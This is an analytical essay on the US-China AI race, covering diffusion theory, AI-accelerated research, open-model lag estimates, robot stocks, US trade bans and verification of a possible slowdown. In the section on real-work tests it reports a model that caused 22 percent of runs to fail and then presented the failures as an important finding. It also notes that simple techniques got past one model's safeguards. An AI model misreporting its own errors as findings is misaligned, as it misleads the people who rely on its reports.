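Three cases are a small sample, and each has other explanations. Japan's growth slowed in the 1990s after its property and share prices collapsed and as its workforce began to shrink. Japan might have fallen behind the United States even with twice as many programmers.

The evidence on China is also dated, since the index data come from around 2020, before the AI+ policy and before Chinese laboratories released strong open-weight models. In the Sinica podcast episode *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked Ding whether enthusiasm for open source might be closing the deficit. The surveys of AI use that CSIS compared don't settle this, because their results differ on which country is ahead and whether the countries are nearly level.

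Ding also limits the theory to economic growth. Ding told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (Ding, 2023), and later that year the US Senate's intelligence committee (Ding, 2023), that assessments centred on innovation may rightly come first for prestige, control over supply chains and military power. Governments that worry about weapons therefore can't assume the conclusion about growth applies to military power.

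The most serious objection is that AI, unlike electricity, may help to improve itself. A country that got electric motors a year late could still catch up by installing them faster, but a model that helps to build its successor might give the country that owns it a lead that keeps growing. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, are among those who treat the contest to lead in AI as decisive. Ding disagrees with both.

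### A lead that compounds

One argument for having the best models is that a lead in them compounds. Researchers use their best model to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so they finish the next model sooner. That model helps them more, so the following cycle is even shorter. A rival with a worse model gets less help and falls further behind with each cycle.

There is now some evidence that the first part of this is happening. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a leading American AI company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR's main estimates, as reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI. METR would not be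 surprised if the true figure for overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues put AI's own contribution at 1.7 times, which is about 2 raised to the power 0.8. The same calculation gives roughly 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

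These forecasts rest heavily on one estimate for one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Even on its most aggressive settings, the forecasters' own model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November, and they couldn't confidently explain why it was wrong. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The direction of the evidence is fairly clear, but the size of the effect is much less clear.

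A faster laboratory gives its country a lasting lead only if rivals can't copy the results. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a model that can do the work of AI researchers is built in the near future, China could probably steal its training recipe and perhaps its weights. Chinese developers already train models on the output of American ones. But China would still need chips to run a stolen model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If AI agents do most of the research, the United States, with about seven times the computing power, can run many more of them than China, even when both countries have the same model.

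### Uses that need only a few users

Some military uses of AI don't depend on how many firms have adopted it. An intelligence agency, for example, needs one excellent model, good data and enough computing power to sort intercepted messages, and wider use of AI in foundries wouldn't help it do this.

Cyber operations are the clearest example, and events in 2026 tested what a lead is worth. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that it has strong abilities of the same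 kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other testers also rate GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model in this field.

The lead therefore gave defenders about five months, which helps only if users install the repairs. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A hospital that updates its computers once a quarter gains little from a laboratory's five-month head start. Defence therefore depends partly on diffusion, even though a handful of users can carry out the attacks.

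### How far behind are Chinese models?

Everything above depends on the size of the gap, which analysts usually give in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding the first day when a publicly available closed model scored as high as a given open-weight model on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368.

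The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, and it will drop again when somebody releases a better open model, so a single figure can be off by a month or more in either direction. The lag of open models is also different from the lag of a country's models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind because the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

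Some tests show a smaller gap between Chinese and American models than Raschka does. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on another index when it appeared in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and three other leading American models scored 53. Kimi cost half as much as Opus 5.5.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones tend to be longer for particular skills. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares scores on Epoch's cyber index, where GLM-5.3 leads the open models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a somewhat narrower gap for two earlier Chinese models, and a wider one through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* analyses 17 benchmarks, separating those with public questions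 from those with private ones. *What comes next with open models*, an Interconnects newsletter article, gives a general judgement covering the whole history of open models.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Combined index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
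| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Interconnects | General judgement | 6–18 months |

The comparison between public and private benchmarks is probably the most informative. Developers can train on questions that resemble public ones, and a small laboratory under pressure to look competitive has a strong incentive to do so. If that is why the public gap is smaller, the three-month figure makes Chinese models look better than they are. The furniture result is also relevant to manufacturing, since a robot on an assembly line needs to understand how parts fit together.

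These estimates exclude unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model for its own research has a larger lead than the public record shows, and the compounding argument is about that kind of use.

### High scores and unfinished work

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's staff gave the best models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but the staff would have sent back the work for revision or discarded it on every task. In one experiment, a model set a limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

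A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's own benchmark index. If two models with nearly the same score can differ this much at real work, a gap of a few index points between an American and a Chinese model is weak evidence of which would be more useful in an engineering office.

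Results on complete jobs are similar, but they are improving faster. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers an index of real freelance projects, including 3D design, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best model passed on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best model when the index began.

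Better models become more useful in steps. A drawing that is 65 percent right still needs an engineer to find the mistakes, which may take as long as drawing it again, while one that is reliably right saves the whole job. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that work. The country with the best model reaches each threshold first, but its firms still have to change how they work. If that takes two years, a three-month lead doesn't help much.

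Models became good enough for many tasks some time ago. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Their benchmark deliberately covers only fields where the best models should be worth paying for, such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and AI research. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation. Counting defects on seat covers in a factory is that kind of work.

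### A small model of quality and use

A simple formula shows how quality and use trade off against each other:

benefit = model quality × share of tasks that use it

Suppose the quality of the best models, meaning the value they add to an average task, doubles every year. No benchmark measures this value directly. One country, the leader, has models of quality 100 and uses them in 15 percent of its tasks, so its benefit is 15. Another, the broad adopter, has models that are three months behind, with a quality of 84, but uses them in 30 percent of its tasks, so its benefit is about 25.

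The broad adopter is well ahead. To break even, its share of tasks needs to exceed the leader's by this factor:

2^(lag ÷ time in which quality doubles)

A country three months behind would need to use AI in 1.19 times the leader's share of tasks to match the leader, so 18 percent of tasks would be enough. A seven-month lag, like those for cyber and furniture, requires 1.5 times the leader's share, and an 18-month lag requires 2.8 times. If progress speeds up equally in both countries and the lag stays fixed, the same country stays ahead. This is the case Ding describes, in which both countries get the technology at nearly the same time and the one that uses it better wins.

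Suppose AI speeds up the leader's research by 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimate, but does not speed up the broad adopter's. The table shows each country's benefit if the shares of tasks stay the same. The last column assumes instead that the broad adopter copies the leader's models three months after they appear.

| Years from now | Leader, no speed-up | Leader, 1.7 times faster | Broad adopter at its old pace | Broad adopter copying after three months |
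|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 | 49 | 50 | 73 |
| 2 | 60 | 158 | 101 | 236 |
| 3 | 120 | 514 | 202 | 766 |

If the rival keeps its old pace, the faster leader overtakes it after about 13 months and has two and a half times its benefit after three years. If the rival copies the leader after three months, the leader doesn't overtake it at this speed. The leader's research would have to go more than four times as fast as before, so that three months of progress more than doubled quality and outweighed the rival's double share of tasks. The speed-up makes copying less effective, because three months contain more progress, but the rival still gets about one and a half times the leader's benefit.

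The date of overtaking depends heavily on how much AI speeds up the leader's research. With a speed-up of 1.2 times, the low end of METR's range, the leader needs almost four years, and in that time its own firms could have closed the gap by doubling their use of AI. With a speed-up of 2.4 times, it needs about six months. The Chinese laboratories also use AI in their research, and if their speed-up is 1.3 times while the leader's is 1.7, overtaking takes almost two years.

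In the formula, benefit keeps rising with quality, but a camera that already finds every cracked casting can't find more. If quality above 150 added no value in factory work, both countries would pass that level within a year, after which the leader's benefit would stay at 22.5 and the broad adopter's at 45. For chip design or drug research, the ceiling may be so high that it never matters. The formula also treats quality and use as independent, but better models are easier to adopt because they need less supervision and less engineering around them, which favours the leader. Price favours the broad adopter, because a cheap model that a firm can run on its own computer spreads faster.

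A country can't use AI in more than 100 percent of its tasks, so if the country with the best models uses AI in 15 percent of its tasks, a rival's share can be at most 6.7 times as large. The formula sets no such limit on a lead in model quality. If that lead compounds and the rival can't copy the better models, the rival eventually loses, and its wider use of AI only delays the loss.

### When thinking is cheap

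If the compounding argument is right, AI will eventually be able to do nearly all the thinking an economy needs. Machines, materials and energy would then limit output. A laboratory could design a thousand gearboxes in an afternoon, but a workshop that cuts one prototype a week could still test only 52 a year.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought expect physical production to speed up in stages. At first, AI would tell human workers what to do and how, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace human manual labor, and robot factories would build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar think such a system could double about once a year with existing physical technology. Much smaller and faster machines might later shorten the doubling time further.

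If AI makes cognitive work cheap and robots then begin to build robots, the factories a country already has would matter a great deal. At first, the number of workers would matter, and China has about 122 million people in manufacturing against roughly 13 million in the United States. Once robots build robots, the number of robots each country starts with would matter. China had about five times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2024, a lead of 2.3 doublings. If both stocks doubled every year, the ratio would stay at five to one and the absolute gap would double every year too. If China's stock doubled every twelve months, an American stock that doubled every nine months would take seven years to catch up, and one that doubled every six months would take a little over two.

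The country with the best AI could still win despite starting behind in manufacturing, if its AI makes factories multiply much faster. Better designs might do that. The country could also use its allies' factories, since Japan, South Korea and Germany have large robot industries.

The number of robots is a crude measure of the capacity to build more. Most robots in Chinese factories repeat one fixed motion, and none could build a copy of itself. For a system to double in a year, its supply of everything from motors and magnets to electricity and ore would have to double too. Rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open on average. AI might shorten that by finding deposits and speeding up the engineering, but it couldn't shorten the time needed to get permits and land. A doubling time of three or four years may be more realistic at first, and that would still be faster than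 any large economy has ever grown for long.

Under this argument, factory programmes have a value that they lack in Ding's theory, which focuses on whether firms use the new technology well. In an industrial explosion, even an old robot arm without AI could be worth having if engineers can later fit it with a camera and a better controller. The order of events also matters, because if AI research speeds up first and one country's lead in software becomes decisive within months, for example through cyber operations, that country might not need the larger industrial base.

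### Which conditions decide

The answer probably depends most on how quickly Chinese developers can copy leading American models. So far the public lag of Chinese models is still measured in months, while American companies report that AI is speeding up their research. If the lag is still three to seven months at the end of 2027, and the speed-up at American laboratories has continued, then ideas and outputs are leaking fast enough for wide use to matter. A lag that grows to a year or more on private benchmarks would be evidence that the American lead compounds. The evidence would be stronger if the capability gap also grew, because three months of progress at double speed equals six months at the old speed.

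The answer also depends on the task. For inspection, scheduling and most other factory work, last year's model is often good enough, and the country that installs it in more plants gains more. For AI research and cyberattacks, a few people with the best model can matter more than a million ordinary users, and a rival can't make up for a weaker model by using it more widely. A government could sensibly pursue both wide use and the best models, though in China the two compete for scarce chips.

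The answer also depends on how quickly AI advances. Ding's cases unfolded over decades, long enough for schools to train a generation of mechanics. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave a year or two. If they are right, China's factory programme will reach its 2027 targets at about the time its rivals' laboratories stop needing human researchers, and the outcome will depend on the machines and skilled workers already in place. If AI research slows down because experiments need more computing power than anyone can build, or because governments impose limits, the contest will again be the slower one Ding describes, in which skills and ordinary firms matter most.

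## How do factory programmes change the AI race between states?

China's factory programme can change the AI race even if it never raises output, because other governments react to it. Some see the number of Chinese robots as a military threat, and others restrict Chinese goods to protect their own producers. Factory programmes also affect whether rival states could agree to slow down frontier AI, since some states would lose more from a slowdown than others.

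### Factory robots as a military warning

A security dilemma arises when a state strengthens itself for peaceful or defensive reasons and a rival, unsure of its intentions, arms in response. Suppose a country buys 100,000 robots for its car plants. Its neighbour's defence planners know that some of those plants could machine shell bodies in a long war, so they order more missiles. The first country's generals respond by planning how to convert the car plants, and both countries now have more reason to fear a conflict that neither wanted.

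The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worse when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Factories are even harder to judge, because their equipment may have no military purpose. China's policy of military-civil fusion adds to the difficulty. Nextgov's *US needs to flesh out strategy to counter China’s robotics advances* (2026), a report on a House hearing, describes private firms' advances as directly benefiting the Chinese military under this policy. The evidence for that is good for drones and shipyards but thin for most other industries, so the suspicion Beijing attracts is out of proportion to the capacity its arms plants gain.

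American officials and analysts often cite robot counts as evidence of the threat from China. War on the Rocks reports that Rush Doshi, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told a House committee in March 2026 that China had installed roughly 300,000 industrial robots in a year, ten times the American figure. In April, Robbins (2026) gave Congress the 2023 figures of 276,288 for China and 37,587 for the United States, a ratio of about seven to one. *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, discusses factory installations and then the robotic "wolf" that the Chinese army showed at its September 2025 parade. In Britain, a guest commentary published by the defence institute RUSI uses similar counts in an argument about military robots.

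China installs more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined, but by the International Federation of Robotics' estimates it has a little under half of the robots at work. The economist Helper (2026) therefore overstated China's lead when telling Congress that it operates more than the rest of the world combined. China also has more manufacturing workers than the United States, and per manufacturing worker the United States installed about as many robots as China in 2025.

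Demaitre reported on 8 April that Aaron Prather of ASTM International expected the federation's downward revision of China's robot density to affect how people discuss robots and geopolitics. Robbins's testimony to Congress two weeks later suggests the revision made little difference. Robbins spoke about robot installations, which the revision did not change.

A planner who wants to know whether China is preparing for war would learn more from new plants for propellant, explosives and rocket motors than from robot counts, because those plants have few civilian uses. Robot counts are popular partly because they are public and easy to compare.

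The fear may still be reasonable. The RUSI commentary argues that military robots depend on much the same manufacturing skills as civilian ones, and may even use the same parts. If a state intends to use its factories for war, the threat is real and not a misunderstanding. But the documents that American officials cite don't show that China intends this, and Chinese officials could make a similar case against the United States. The AI + Manufacturing initiative does not list defence among its aims, whereas President Trump stressed in his October 2026 proclamation on imported robots that the United States needs robots to build tanks, ships and munitions.

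Alarm about robots also leads to proposals for American factory programmes. ITIF's *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026), from a Washington think tank, contrasts at least $6 billion of Chinese robotics subsidies with the roughly $30 million budget of the ARM Institute, the Pentagon-backed robotics centre in Pittsburgh. The comparison sets all of China's subsidies against a single American institute and leaves out US tax relief. It could still persuade Congress to spend more, which would in turn worry Chinese planners.

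The effect on frontier AI is less direct. One lawmaker at the April hearing said the United States might be winning the race to build AI "brains" but was "losing the race to build and deploy the bodies". A government that believes this could build more robots, or push harder for better models in the hope that they make up for the shortage. Pushing for better models is quicker, because American companies already lead in models and a robot industry takes years to build.

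### Surplus output and foreign producers

Subsidised factories often make more than their home market can absorb. Suppose a Chinese robot maker can build 10,000 arms a year but has domestic orders for 7,000. Each arm costs 60,000 yuan in parts and labour, and the plant's fixed costs come to 20,000 yuan per arm at full output. The firm can sell the other 3,000 abroad at 70,000 yuan each. That price is below the full cost of 80,000 yuan, but the exports bring in 30 million yuan towards fixed costs the firm has to pay anyway. A German rival with the same costs would lose 10,000 yuan on every arm if it had to match this price on all its sales.

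Shipbuilding is the clearest case of subsidies displacing foreign production. About 70 percent of the extra ships that China's subsidies produced replaced Japanese and South Korean ones. The evidence for robots is mixed. Demaitre reports that a German industry association warned in February 2026 that Germany was losing market share. But foreign suppliers' sales in China grew faster than Chinese suppliers' in 2025.

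Chinese producers suffer too. CSIS reports that total profits in China's electric-vehicle industry fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024, as firms competed for sales and government support. The Chinese government has begun investigating price-cutting in oversubsidised industries. If it manages to close weak plants, China will have less surplus to export, and foreign governments will have less reason to retaliate.

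### American bans and tariffs

The strictest US measure covers mobile robots. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026), which must authorise most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States, stopped authorising new foreign-made mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged machines. Models it had already approved can stay on sale. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) records that the agency had done the same to foreign drones in December 2025 and to home routers in March 2026.

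The FCC's ban on foreign-made advanced robots excludes fixed industrial robots, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). It therefore does not cover the welding and assembly arms that make up most of China's robot stock. The FCC's stated reasons for the ban are concerns about supply chains, surveillance and remote takeover of the robots.

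The ban also affects allies and some American firms. A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65 percent of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. Japanese and German parts count as foreign. Morgan Stanley estimates that the parts for Tesla's Optimus humanoid cost $46,000, so under the 65 percent threshold Tesla could buy at most about $16,000 of them abroad. Companies that miss the threshold can ask the Pentagon for a waiver until 1 January 2028, but they must state how many people they will hire and how much they will invest in the United States.

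Fixed robots and other machinery fall under a separate process. Stan (2026), in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*, reports that Trump's proclamation of 28 October rests on Section 232, a 1962 law that lets a president restrict imports on security grounds. The proclamation orders trade talks and sets no new tariffs, but tariffs or quotas may follow if the talks fail. According to Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, the negotiating period ends on 26 April 2027.

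| US measure | What it affects | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FCC list | New models of foreign mobile robots | In force since July |
| Metals tariffs | Fixed industrial machinery, among other goods | Temporarily reduced rate of 15%, set in April |
| Section 232 on drones | Foreign drones and key parts | Trump ordered tariffs in August |
| Section 232 on robots and machinery | Robots, industrial machinery and their parts | Talks, with no new tariffs |
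| House defence bill | Military use of Chinese humanoids; Pentagon review of a nationwide ban | Passed the House in July |
| American Security Robotics Act | Federal purchases of ground robots from certain foreign makers | Bill introduced in March |

The Pentagon review and the proposed military ban address a gap in the FCC's ban, which does not apply to the federal government's own purchases. The Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026) describes the review, and Chen, in the South China Morning Post, describes the proposed ban. The metals rate comes from the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Sets New Drone Section 232 Tariffs* covers the order on drones, which cites the needs of the defence industry.

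Tariffs on machinery would make it harder to automate American factories. The full first-year tax deduction is worth roughly $36,000 on a $1 million robot cell, while a 15 percent duty on it would cost $150,000. Sun calculates that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it bought in 2025, and that domestic output would have to grow by 63 to 83 percent to replace those imports. Sun found no American company confirmed to build precision grinders in volume. Until one exists, a tariff on grinders would mostly raise costs for the plants that make precision parts, including parts for weapons.

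Other governments have acted product by product. The European Union has charged extra duties of up to 35.3 percent on Chinese electric cars since 2024. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, South Korea's trade commission found that makers from China and from Japan, an American ally, were selling robot arms at unfairly low prices. It recommended provisional duties of about 21 to 44 percent to protect South Korean robot makers.

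How much these measures slow China depends on how many countries adopt them. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, predicts in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) that the US ban will not materially slow China's humanoid makers, because the country has a large manufacturing base and other export markets. Rhodium Group argues that China needs foreign customers to profit from connected machines, and that common rules among the rich democracies could leave Chinese factories with capacity they cannot use. Both could be right, since Li is describing a ban by one country. But the United States makes a joint policy harder when it counts parts from allies as foreign.

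Restrictions could also spread from robots to models. The Associated Press reported in July that the US government was weighing limits on Chinese open-weight models. Such limits would reduce Chinese developers' reach among foreign users, but American factories would lose some of the cheapest models available.

### Who would lose from a slowdown?

On the day of the FCC's ban, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research that produces better AI. In November Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, proposed US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training.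 Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A US law would not bind Chinese laboratories. If the next generation of American models came 90 days later and Chinese developers kept their pace, the roughly three-month lead that Raschka measured would almost disappear. But some Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones, so they would slow down too.

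A full halt binding both countries would affect them differently. The table is based on the earlier example of a leader that uses AI in 15 percent of its tasks and a broad adopter, three months behind, that uses it in 30 percent, with AI speeding up the leader's research by 1.7 times. It shows each country's benefit from AI after one year, with and without a halt, if neither changes how widely it uses AI.

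| Country | No halt | One-year halt | Benefit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 49 | 15 | 34 |
| Broad adopter, at its old pace | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Broad adopter, copying the leader after three months | 73 | 25 | 48 |

If the broad adopter can't copy the leader's models, it gives up less in a halt than the leader does. A halt also stops the leader from overtaking it, which would otherwise happen after about 13 months. Beijing would then have good reason to accept a halt, and Washington to refuse one. If the broad adopter can copy the models, it gives up more than the leader and has little to fear from the race, so Beijing would be the reluctant party. Whether Chinese developers can keep copying American models therefore matters as much to an agreement as how widely China uses AI.

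The numbers are invented and leave out two effects of a halt. Factories would keep adopting existing models, which would favour the country with the more effective factory programme. A halt to large training runs would also free computing power for AI agents in factories, which would help China more because its chips are scarcer. But Chinese officials might suspect that Washington wanted to halt the race while it was ahead.

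The calculation also leaves out the danger that motivates the proposals. A government that fears losing control of advanced AI may accept a worse position relative to its rival. Rhodium thinks shared fear of models that can carry out powerful cyberattacks is pushing both governments towards common rules on access to them, and could even lead to a credible dialogue on AI safety. Factory programmes may strengthen the motive for such rules, because connecting furnaces, robots and order systems to AI gives attackers more targets. A state with many automated factories therefore has more to gain from limits on these models.

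### What could inspectors check?

Large training runs leave physical traces. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws roughly 140 megawatts with its cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and a long run may last for weeks. Satellites can find the building, and chipmakers' sales records give some idea of what is inside. But a data centre that trains models looks much like one that runs them for customers from the outside, so inspectors would need access to its computing logs to tell them apart. Developers can also split a run between sites or rent chips abroad. Better training methods make runs harder to detect every year, because a developer can train an equally capable model with a smaller run.

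AI in ordinary factories is far harder to monitor than AI in large data centres. If an agreement limited AI use in a million workshops, 1,000 inspectors each visiting one workshop every working day would need four years to see them all once. Stationing ten permanent inspectors at each of 20 large data centres would take only 200 people. A workshop owner could also move a vision model to a memory stick before a visit and reinstall it afterwards.

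Amodei's waiting period restricts how a laboratory uses a finished model internally, and no satellite could detect that use. The rule is still enforceable, because only a few companies build such models and evaluators could work in their offices. A rule on training or use is practical when there are few places to inspect.

An agreement between states would therefore probably limit frontier laboratories and exempt factories. American negotiators could object that it restrained their country's main strength and not China's. The exemption would make the terms easier for Beijing to accept, but China would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres that may also serve its armed forces.

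### Do deployment-minded states race less?

Some analysts think China's emphasis on deployment calms the race. CSIS cites Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, who argue that American technology companies are distracted by artificial general intelligence while China prioritises near-term uses. If that is right, China has less reason to take risks at the frontier. A shoe factory that gets a better cutting system three months late loses three months of savings. A government could lose far more from the same delay if it expects the first laboratory to automate AI research to stay ahead for good, so it might let its laboratories skip safety tests.

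Chinese planning documents partly support this view. The AI+ policy does not mention the United States, and the AI + Manufacturing initiative sets no target for leading the world in AI research.

The Chinese state's heavy investment in chipmaking does not by itself show that China's AI ambitions extend beyond factories, because a government that cared only about factories would also want chips for its AI agents. The behaviour of the laboratories is stronger evidence. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are still pursuing artificial general intelligence, according to Rhodium. China's leading developers also repeatedly say that a shortage of computing power holds them back, so they would apparently train larger models if they could.

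China seems to be hedging, with planners who count on gradual gains and laboratories that hope for a breakthrough. Looser US chip controls would test whether its restraint so far comes more from its beliefs about AI or from a shortage of chips. If most of the new chips went to training frontier models, the shortage would appear to be the main reason. If they went mainly to factories and online services, the view that factory programmes calm the race would gain support. For now, American officials considering a 90-day wait have to plan for what Chinese laboratories could do in that time, even if planners in Beijing expect no breakthrough.
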